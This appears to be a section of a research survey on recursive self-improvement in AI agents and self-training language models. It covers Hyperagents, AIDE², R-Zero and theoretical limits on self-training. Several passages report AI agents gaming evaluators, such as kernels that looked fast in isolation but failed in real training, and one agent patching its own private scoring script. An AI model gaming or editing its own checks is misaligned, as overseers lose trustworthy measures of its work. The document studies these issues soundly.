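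Self-editing did improve the share of edits that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, this share rose from 43% in the first half of the DGM's run to 55% in the second. When the initial agent made every edit, the share fell from 42% to 23%, probably because that agent struggled more as the code changed. This is some evidence of recursive self-improvement, but the improvement is bounded. At most 100% of edits can work, so a system that starts at 43% can increase its output of working agents by a factor of at most 2.3.

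## Hyperagents and AIDE²: changing the procedure that makes the changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) can rewrite an agent's code, but not the prompt that guides the choice of what to rewrite. If this prompt draws attention to the wrong things, running more rounds will not correct it. A programmer could add a second program to improve the prompt, but that program would itself be fixed, and improving it would take a third.

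The DGM can use a fixed prompt because coding and self-editing require the same skill. Agents for other kinds of task don't have this overlap.

### Who manages the learning

In *Position* (2025), Liu and van der Schaar argue that lasting self-improvement requires intrinsic metacognition, in which the agent itself knows what it can do and how it might learn, plans what to learn next, and checks whether its way of learning is working. In most self-improving agents, people have settled these matters in advance, which Liu and van der Schaar call extrinsic metacognition. Metacognition still counts as intrinsic if a person first instructed the agent to do it, as long as the agent makes the decisions while it learns.

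They expect extrinsic arrangements to fail when the domain changes or when the agent becomes more capable. A loop that retrains a model on its correct answers suits mathematics, but it is little use for motor skills, which have no answer to check. A loop that relies on an agent to check its own work becomes less effective once the agent can produce solutions that it cannot judge.

Voyager, the Minecraft player, falls between the two kinds because it chooses its own tasks but always learns in the same way. Liu and van der Schaar found few systems, if any, that revise how they learn.

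Their evidence for the benefits is thin. They compare three agents that differ in many other respects, and they call their observations preliminary. They also don't want the agent to take over everything, since it could get stuck in an unproductive loop or drift away from what people value. They suggest that people and the agent share the work, for example by having people set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

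### One editable program

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the task agent and the meta agent into a single Python program that the meta agent can edit, which they call a hyperagent. They released the paper in March 2026 and revised it in November. Its lead author, Jenny Zhang, also led the work on the DGM.

The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent passes the task to a foundation model and returns the reply. Its meta agent is a foundation model with a command line, a file editor and a one-sentence prompt to modify any part of the codebase. The meta agent can also look up the results of earlier versions and the number of rounds left.

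The archive works much as it does in the DGM, but the parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program and can change the code for the meta agent itself. If the child later becomes a parent, its version of the meta agent makes the edits.

In one run, the meta agent gave itself a memory file, which it used while improving a task agent that predicts whether a conference will accept a research paper. The file compared three versions:

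| Version | Correct predictions | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% |

The agent noted that version 55 was too harsh, that version 64 had the best balance, and that a later change made version 66 far too lenient. It then wrote explicit grounds for rejection and told the task agent to reject borderline papers. The first meta agent had no such memory, and nobody had asked for one. Other additions included a program that compares recent scores with older ones, a warning when nearly all predictions are the same, and advice to change things cautiously when few rounds remain.

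Zhang and colleagues linked these additions to the gains by reading the code, but did not measure each addition's effect. Comparisons of whole systems provide better evidence.

### Coding, paper review and robots

The scores are medians of five runs per method, with 95% confidence intervals. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (interval 23.1–28.0%) over 80 rounds. This 18-point gain is similar to the DGM's 16.5 points, although the hyperagents weren't designed for coding.

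The other experiment covered two tasks in the same run of 100 rounds. In paper review, the agent reads a paper and predicts whether it will be accepted. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements, and the robot then learns by reinforcement learning to score well. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

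Each baseline changes one thing. In the customised DGM, a person rewrote the instruction prompt for these tasks. In another, the first meta agent makes every edit, so improvements to the meta agent never take effect. The last has no archive and always edits the newest version.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
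| Customised DGM | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent only | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agent's judgement improved, because the initial agent scored zero for replying in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the right one. That part may be large. During development, one version accepted 99% of papers and was still right about 49% of them, so an agent with no judgement could score about 0.5 once its format was correct. A median of 0.0 also means that at least three of a baseline's five runs ended with an agent that scored zero, so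 the paper-review column largely shows which systems fixed the format.

The robot results do not depend on format in the same way, but the hyperagents' lead is smaller. Rewarding height directly makes the robot stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The customised DGM often stopped at this solution, while the hyperagents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump.

The hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions on the two tasks. Their lead over the customised DGM was not significant on either task. With five runs per method, the statistical test can detect a significant difference only if one method wins all five pairings, so it would miss a modest advantage. The results do support the claim that hyperagents can do about as well as a system whose prompt a person has adapted to the task.

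### Measuring the ability to improve

A higher task score does not show that the meta agent has become a better editor. To measure that separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and may produce up to $k$ new task agents. If $A^*$ is the one with the best score on a validation set, and $S$ is the score on a separate test set, then

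$$\text{imp@}k(M, A) = S(A^*) - S(A)$$

Suppose $A$ scores 0.20 on the test set and $M$ makes three new agents. Their validation scores are 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50, and their test scores are 0.44, 0.50 and 0.53. The second agent has the best validation score, so imp@3 is $0.50 - 0.20 = 0.30$, even though the third has a higher test score. $M$ stays the same, so imp@3 measures how well $M$ improves a task agent, not how well it improves itself.

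The group used this measure to test whether better editing carries over to a new subject. They took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robots, and gave it 50 rounds to build a program that grades solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. To choose the five, they looked at how much an agent's descendants had improved on it:

$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

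Here $D(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s descendants, $\alpha$ is an agent's score, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between $i$ and $j$. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.45, and its grandchild scores 0.70. The agent's growth score is $(0.10 \times 0.6 - 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.20 \times 0.36)/3 = 0.034$. This resembles how the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, but gives more credit to improvements that come within fewer generations.

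The transferred hyperagents reached an imp@50 of 0.630, while agents from the customised DGM, which had done well on the earlier tasks, reached 0.0. A transferred hyperagent contains both a task agent and a meta agent, so either could be responsible for the result. The revised paper separates their effects by undoing the code changes in each hyperagent's history that affected one or the other.

| What was transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
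|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The worst run with a transferred meta agent did far better than the best run with neither part. Rong He found no sign that better coders made more valuable edits in the DGM, but here the editing procedure clearly improved, and the improvement was useful in a new subject.

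In this test too, the initial grader scored zero because its answers were unreadable. A meta agent that has learned to inspect failed attempts will soon notice this, but one that only follows the instruction to modify any part of the code may not. Some of the 0.62 therefore comes from simply fixing the format. It would help to compare that score with the initial grader's score after correcting only its format.

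In longer runs, the transferred skill seemed to save time more than it raised the final score. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could also change, hyperagents that started with the transferred skill scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, but the difference was not significant. When the starting point was ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that already gave readable answers, 200 rounds raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Most of this gain came from solutions that deserved partial or nearly full marks, which ProofAutoGrader had often graded as entirely right or wrong.

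### What hyperagents cannot change

A hyperagent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. It cannot change the foundation model's weights, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change how the system chose parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop the hyperagent from gaming the evaluator, and to make the runs comparable.

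In a side experiment, hyperagents could also change how parents were selected. They started with random selection, and in every run they soon wrote a rule that gave a bonus to agents with few children, a standard way to balance trying new options against using good ones. The average test score over the two tasks was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the hyperagents' own rules and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. The differences were not significant, and they give no reason to think the hyperagents' rules were better than the human-designed one.

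Improvement also levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The revised paper suggests that the fixed tasks and scores may be the cause, and says the experiments do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The number of rounds also doesn't measure how much computation was used, because a later version can call its model more often within one round. A run of 100 rounds on paper review and robots used about 84 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

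### AIDE²: a research agent that another agent rewrites

Weco AI, a company that builds AI research agents, announced AIDE² on July 14, 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). Weco describes the system in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It has a different arrangement, with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task, such as training a model to make more accurate predictions. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness.

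The inner agent gets a public score for each attempt. It works until it has spent a fixed sum of money, then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score:

$$\text{grade} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the private score of the solution that the agent submits for task $t$. The outer agent always edits the agent with the best grade so far, and a rewrite takes its place only by getting a higher grade. The fixed budget stops a rewrite from winning just by spending more.

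Separating the public and private scores matters because an agent can tune its solution to the public data. If a rewrite raised the public score from 0.80 to 0.84 but lowered the private score from 0.75 to 0.73, for example, AIDE² would reject it. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent's public score.

In the main run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 of the production agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

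The starting agent always built on its best solution and included the full history of attempts in its prompts. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left more of the budget for further attempts.

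One new rule, meant to avoid choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed the choice in the runs that Srikanth and colleagues replayed. The agent also added a patch to stop a single failed test case from crashing one task's private scoring script. The patch appears to be a genuine repair, but an agent that can patch its scoring could also do so dishonestly. Part of the rise in the grade may also come from this patch rather than from better research.

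### Tests outside the loop

Selecting the best of many rewrites on the same private data can exaggerate progress, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested on four benchmarks that the run had not used. The table gives mean scores with one standard error.

| Agent | ALE-Bench, contest problems | MLE-Bench, machine learning | WeatherBench 2, forecasting | FML-Bench, research code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
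| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Agent after step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Final agent | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the improvements are real. The evidence that it overtook two years of human work is weaker. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, its lead over the production agent is small enough to be due to chance. It clearly beat the production agent on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better there than the starting agent, so this win is weak evidence that it surpassed the human work. The WeatherBench 2 result is the most striking, because the selection tasks included nothing like it and all three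 runs found nearly the same improvement to a weather model, but it is only one task.

During the eight-day run, every research agent used Gemini 3 Flash. The tests on ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench used the same model, but WeatherBench 2 used Gemini 3.1 Pro and FML-Bench used GPT-5.4, so the gains did not depend on a single model. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, the final agent on Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858, while the starting agent on Fable 5, a much more expensive model, scored 1796. On MLE-Bench, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

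Another test measured how often agents gamed the evaluator. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Srikanth's group then put the kernels into real training programs. They counted a kernel as gaming if it appeared more than 2% faster alone but crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in real training.

The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) also reports a drop in Weco's first announcement, from 63% to 34%. But there were only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the gap between 32% and 39% is just three combinations. The measure also counts kernels that an agent honestly failed to make robust. One likely reason for the drop is a line in the final agent's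 prompts with a reminder about the private data and an instruction to find solutions that generalise, though Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrite was responsible.

### The editor that stayed the same

Weco's production agent was the outer agent throughout the eight-day run. The research agent improved but never edited itself, so AIDE² has the kind of fixed meta agent that hyperagents were designed to replace.

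Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which they put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop. If it improved research agents better than the production agent did, each gain might lead to larger ones. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the step-47 agent got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call it faster. They say more runs would be too expensive.

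Hyperagents thus have better evidence of improved editing, and AIDE² has better evidence of useful results outside its own loop.

| Question | Hyperagents | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The code of the task agent and the meta agent | The research agent's harness |
| What recombines | No automatic mixing: a child has one parent, but its editor can borrow ideas from the whole archive | No automatic mixing: each rewrite starts from the best agent, but the editor can see earlier proposals |
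| Who sets the tasks | The researchers, mostly from existing benchmarks | The researchers |
| Who judges | Past conference decisions, a robot simulator, coding tests and expert grades | Scores on private data |
| What stays fixed | The foundation models, tasks, evaluator, number of rounds and, in the main experiments, parent selection | The foundation models, tasks, budgets, selection rule and, in the main run, the outer agent |

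### A scale of self-improvement

Duan and colleagues offer a five-level scale for such systems in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper about AI that could create its own successors. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes the scale as running from executing improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead the work at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels increasingly find their own weaknesses and decide how to address them.

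Hyperagents are a narrow example of the fifth level because they rewrite the procedure that produces later versions, and the rewritten procedure works better. They do this only within tasks and scores that people chose, so they are not the independent successor-builder described in the paper's title. AIDE² falls around the middle of the levels. Its outer agent decides what to change without human help, but the ignition test did not show any improvement in the process itself.

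Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to think AI will start producing better and better AIs by itself. Evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have let programs improve from feedback for decades, but Bentley argues that true recursive self-improvement would also require a system to improve its training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world.

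By that standard, neither hyperagents nor AIDE² qualifies, since both leave the model's weights and the hardware unchanged. The objection is strong against forecasts of unlimited improvement but weaker against the transfer experiment, which needed no new hardware to show that a meta agent had become better at its job. Sims's genetic algorithm, by comparison, bred better swimmers without improving its own breeding method. Some systems also work on training, the first item on Bentley's list. A-Evolve-Training, which Live Science describes, tested training methods for a language model over four rounds and used the results to plan later experiments, though the model improved only modestly. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that in limited settings systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration.

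AI companies run a looser version of the loop on their own products. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. It also shows that code output per person reached eight times its earlier level in 2026, although more code does not necessarily mean equally faster research. At OpenAI, daily AI spending per researcher rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart discussed by Willison (2026). Willison thinks the steepest part of the rise probably began when staff got early access to GPT-6 Astra. People still do much of the judging. Der Spiegel (2026) reported in the summer that Anthropic's developers had to check the AI's code line by line because too often it did not work. Yang, quoted in the magazine, does not count this as genuine recursive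 self-improvement, partly because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

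## R-Zero: training on self-set questions, and why gains can stop

Hyperagents and AIDE² improve against tasks and scores that people supply. R-Zero, a way of training language models, does without both. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, and made two copies. One copy writes maths questions and the other learns to answer them. R-Zero has no game or simulated world, so it shows what happens when a learner has nothing but its own answers to learn from. (SIMA 2's rewards also come from a model, but that model watches what happened in a game.)

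### Questions without an answer key

Huang and colleagues call the two copies the challenger and the solver. Each round has three steps:

1. The challenger writes questions and the solver, whose weights stay fixed for now, answers each one ten times. Reinforcement learning then trains the challenger to write questions that split the solver's answers.
2. The trained challenger writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that counts as correct. The program keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
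3. The solver trains on these questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it does not.

If $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger's reward for a question is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

At $p = 0.5$ the reward is 1, the maximum. At $p = 0.9$ it is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and if all ten answers agree it is zero. The program also subtracts a repetition penalty equal to the share of the batch that similar questions make up. A question with $p = 0.5$ therefore gets a reward of 0.7 if it and similar questions make up 30% of the batch.

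This reward measures disagreement, which may come from a hard question or a badly worded one. The filter in the second step removes some of the badly worded questions, because very scattered answers often mean a question is ambiguous. When Huang and colleagues left the filter out, the average score on general reasoning tests dropped from 31.2 to 26.7.

A model can learn from a vote among its own answers as long as its wrong answers differ. If the solver gets a question right four times out of ten and gives six different wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote, and training makes the solver give it more often.

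### When the mistakes agree

The vote fails when most attempts make the same mistake. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers there are from 10 to 50, including both ends. The answer is 41, but if most attempts just subtract 10 from 50, the vote picks 40.

| Answer | Attempts | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 41 | 3 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 39 | 1 | 0 | −1.22 |

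The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average (0.6), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.49). A positive signal makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so this training makes the solver less likely to answer 41.

Suppose nine of the ten answers are 40 the next time such a question comes up. Agreement has risen from 60% to 90%, while accuracy has fallen from 30% to 10% or less. The filter now rejects the question because more than seven answers agree, and the challenger's reward for writing it is only 0.2. Such questions drop out of training, so the error stays. *CoVerRL* (2026) calls this the consensus trap.

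### Four rounds

Huang and colleagues ran the loop on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives average scores on seven maths benchmarks, and the share of the 4B model's labels that were right according to Gemini.

| Round | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Correct labels, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
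| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

The 4B model gained 5.5 points in the first round and only one more over the next two rounds, then lost 2.6. Larger models peaked later. All three sizes still scored well above their starting level after four rounds, so the usual word for this decline, "collapse", is too strong here.

Other abilities began to decline before maths did. According to the project page for *R-Zero*, the 4B model's average over maths and general reasoning fell from 34.9 after the second round to 34.6 after the third, while its maths score was still rising.

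A separate check, which used GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions per round as the key, put the labels' accuracy at 79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds. The two checks give different accuracy levels, and either model may have made mistakes, but both show a steady fall. One reason is that the questions got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The solver could still learn from the third round's labels, because 63% of them were right, while no version of the solver got more than 50.5% of those questions right with single answers.

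Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, because the smallest model peaked when 70.6% of its labels were right, whereas the 4B model kept improving until the figure was 48.8%. Those figures come from each model's best round, which exaggerates the difference. In the round when each model first clearly declined, about 51%, 52% and 42% of the labels were right, from the smallest model to the largest. Still, the 4B model gained a little on labels worse than those on which the smaller models declined, so label accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The other possible cause is loss of variety, because a model trained on its own output repeats its own patterns.

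Results were worse when the two roles shared one set of weights. That version's score peaked at 47.3 in the first round, and by the third round only 32.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

### Running the code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a similar method from a few months earlier, gets its answers by running Python code. One model writes short programs and inputs for them, and running each program shows whether the task is valid and what the right output is. The same model then practises predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or working out the program from examples.

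In this setting the counting question becomes the expression `len(range(10, 51))`. Python returns 41, so an answer of 40 gets no reward even if every attempt produces it.

The reward for setting a task also depends on the solver's actual success rate. It is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise one minus that rate. The reward is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved four times in eight, so it is highest for tasks that the solver can only just do.

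Two 7B models practised only on code, yet improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in maths. Larger models also gained more, with 3B, 7B and 14B coding models improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall.

In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, R-Zero scored higher in maths than Absolute Zero, even though the answers Absolute Zero trains on are right. R-Zero reached 49.9 on a 4B model, against 46.4 for Absolute Zero, and 53.7 on an 8B model, against 52.7. (The R-Zero paper gives the 4B model's best average as 49.1 in one place and 49.9 in another.) R-Zero practised maths directly, while Absolute Zero could practise only what Python can check. A less reliable judge can be the better choice for a few rounds if it covers the skill that matters.

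| Question | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights of the challenger and the solver | The weights of one model that plays both roles |
| What recombines | No separate parts: many answers to a question merge into one label by vote | No separate parts: earlier tasks serve as examples when the model writes new ones |
| Who sets the tasks | The challenger | The model itself |
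| Who judges | The solver's own most common answer | Python |
| What stays fixed | The reward formulas, the prompts and the filter | The reward formulas, the kinds of task and the Python interpreter |

### What delays the collapse

In 2026 several groups tried to find out which part of such a loop keeps it stable. R-Zero and Absolute Zero combine a reward with a filter that decides which tasks enter training. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the two. Their solver had to predict the output of Python programs. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language whose outputs are always single, unambiguous integers.

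The table shows accuracy at the end of training. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language. The solver gets an "agreement" reward when its answer matches its other answers.

| Solver's reward | Task-setter's reward based on | Python, filter on | Python, filter off | Small language, filter on | Small language, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outputs | True outputs | 71% | 0.2% | 61% | 50% |
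| True outputs | Its own claimed outputs | not tested | 0.6% | not tested | 58% |
| Agreement | True outputs | 67% | 0.2% | 63% | 38% |
| Agreement | Its own claimed outputs | 67% | 0.7% | 60% | 18% |

With the filter, which supplied only questions that had an answer but never the answer itself, a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself did nearly as well as one rewarded for true outputs. Without the filter, the task-setter wrote Python programs whose output depended on incidental details, such as the order in which a set prints, and training failed even with a reward for true outputs.

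Pu and colleagues conclude that stability depends more on the filter than on the reward. This holds for Python, but the reward also matters when every task has a definite answer, as in the small language. There, without the filter, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting level, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it.

Under an agreement reward, the solver collapsed within about 200 steps of unfiltered Python training. Its answers to the same task almost all matched, but they were almost always wrong. The collapse was faster when the task-setter had access to true outputs, apparently because clean, well-formed tasks are the easiest to agree on.

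Partial leaks in the filter did damage that did not show up in ordinary tests. When the filter let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate output-prediction tests broke down only when the leak reached 40%.

Other groups added a little human data or a second check on the labels. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the challenger a few human-written examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training, which raised an 8B model 3.0 points above R-Zero. *CoVerRL* trains the model to verify answers as well as produce them, and uses the verifier to remove popular but wrong labels. The verifier learns from majority votes at first, so it needs to become more accurate than those votes.

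*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes OPT-Zero, which practises turning word problems into mathematical optimisation problems. A standard optimisation program then computes the best solution, so the check comes from outside the model. OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks without expert-written training data, close to the best methods that use such data.

### An order of evaluators

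In their July 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by how much a learner can trust them. The examples in the right-hand column come from the cases in this report.

| Evaluator | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Works only for formal statements | Self-play in theorem proving |
| Running code: tests, compilers, benchmarks | Passing does not guarantee correctness | Absolute Zero, the Darwin Gödel Machine |
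| Another model's judgement | Limited by the judge's ability, and open to gaming | SIMA 2 |
| The learner's own confidence or agreement | Cheapest, and easiest to game | R-Zero |

Evaluators lower in the table cover more kinds of task. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that the strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from systems that use evaluators near the top. They describe this as a pattern in the 1,250 papers they collected, not a measured law. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey by the Sico Team at Microsoft of roughly 300 papers, finds the same pattern, with diminishing returns where systems rely on their own signals.

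Chen, Wang and Qu describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop that supports the bottom of the ranking. Models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside feedback, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. Adding a single verification step in the third round made that amount rise again.

This pattern may partly reflect how improvement is measured, though, because gains are easier to demonstrate where answers are easy to check. R-Zero also leads Absolute Zero in maths over a short run, contrary to the ranking. The results of Pu and colleagues show that a weak reward can work well behind a strong filter, so a single rank for a whole system hides important differences between its parts.

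Training can also be unstable when the evaluator is trustworthy. Chen, Wang and Qu cite Lin's study of training for code, in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from a real check. We can therefore use the order to judge how much a score means, but not whether training will stay stable.

### Zenil's result

Can theory say when self-training must stop? Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, analyse a model whose successor trains only to reproduce its outputs. If $Q$ is the current model's distribution of outputs and $R$ is the successor's, the successor's expected loss is

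$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The first term is the unpredictability of $Q$, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$ and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so imitating itself gives a model no direction in which to improve.

In practice the copy is imperfect, because each generation learns from a finite sample. Zenil and colleagues measure variety by $V = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$, where $q_i$ is the probability of output $i$. If each generation simply takes over the frequencies in a sample of $N$ outputs from the last, then on average

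$$V_{t+1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V_t$$

If two outputs are equally common, $V = 0.5$. With samples of 100, the expected variety falls to $0.5 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.18$ after 100 generations. Eventually only one output, determined by chance, remains.

Outside information can reverse the drift. Suppose each generation mixes in a share $\alpha_t$ of data from the true distribution. Leaving sampling noise aside, the part of the original error that remains after $t$ generations is

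$$\beta_t = (1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1})$$

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error is left after nine generations and the rest keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of the error remains for ever. The difference is that the first series of shares adds up without limit and the second does not. (With finite samples, the samples must also grow fast enough to drown out the noise.)

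A model need not degenerate when the outside share shrinks to zero, provided that the total correction has no limit. This corrects an earlier, stronger claim, which Chen, Wang and Qu still report, that the model must degenerate in that case.

The result covers less than the paper's subtitle, which declares that self-improvement and the Singularity are not near "without symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use that phrase for any process that builds explicit models, such as programs or equations, and tests them, and they allow that a neural network could do it. They also exclude several kinds of loop from the result:

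- self-play in games such as chess, where fixed rules decide who wins
- theorem proving with a proof checker
- programs that a computer can run and time
- agents that take measurements or run experiments

R-Zero is a less obvious exception. Training rewards its solver for giving its most common answer, rather than teaching it to reproduce each answer as often as it already gives it. This pushes the solver toward the most common answer, so the theorem doesn't rule out R-Zero's early gains or prove that its later decline was inevitable.

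The paper also argues that processing data can make existing information easier to use, although it cannot add information about the outside world that the data lacked. This helps to explain R-Zero's gains. A solver that could find an answer by making ten attempts and voting learns to find it in one. This is a real improvement, but it draws on what the model already contained.

### Does acting in a world solve the problem?

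One reply is that virtual agents are never in this position. An agent in a game gets new information with every move, from a source that doesn't depend on what the agent expects. Zenil and colleagues accept this and don't require the information to come from people.

Voyager shows how well feedback from an environment can work. Some of its programs tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. In Minecraft this fails however many programs try it, and the failure goes back to the model that writes the next program. If R-Zero's solver made the same mistake in most of its attempts, the loop would label it correct.

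But the information has to affect the reward. If SIMA 2's reward model scores a burning campfire as extinguished, the agent learns from that wrong score even though the flames are visible on the screen.

The information also has to be new. Agents in PolyWorld got direct feedback, since bad choices killed them, but the complexity of most populations still levelled off once they had a good enough way to live. Pu and colleagues found a similar ceiling in training without a world, even in stable, well-filtered runs, which they attribute to the task-setter's limited capacity to invent new problems. Agents in contact with a world can therefore avoid the consensus trap and still plateau.

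### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

Self-improvement is bounded if the total gain has a ceiling. Suppose that a first round adds 10 points and each later round adds 60% of the gain before it, so that the gains are 10, 6, 3.6, 2.16 and so on. Their sum is

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.6} = 25$$

The system improves in every round, but its total gain never exceeds 25 points. If each round added 10 points instead, the total would grow without limit. Shrinking gains can also add up without limit. If round $n$ adds $10/n$ points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, and the total has no ceiling, though it grows very slowly.

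| Total gain after | Each gain 60% of the last | Round $n$ adds $10/n$ | Constant gains of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 3 rounds | 19.6 | 18.3 | 30 |
| 5 rounds | 23.1 | 22.8 | 50 |
| 10 rounds | 24.8 | 29.3 | 100 |
| 100 rounds | 25.0 | 51.9 | 1,000 |

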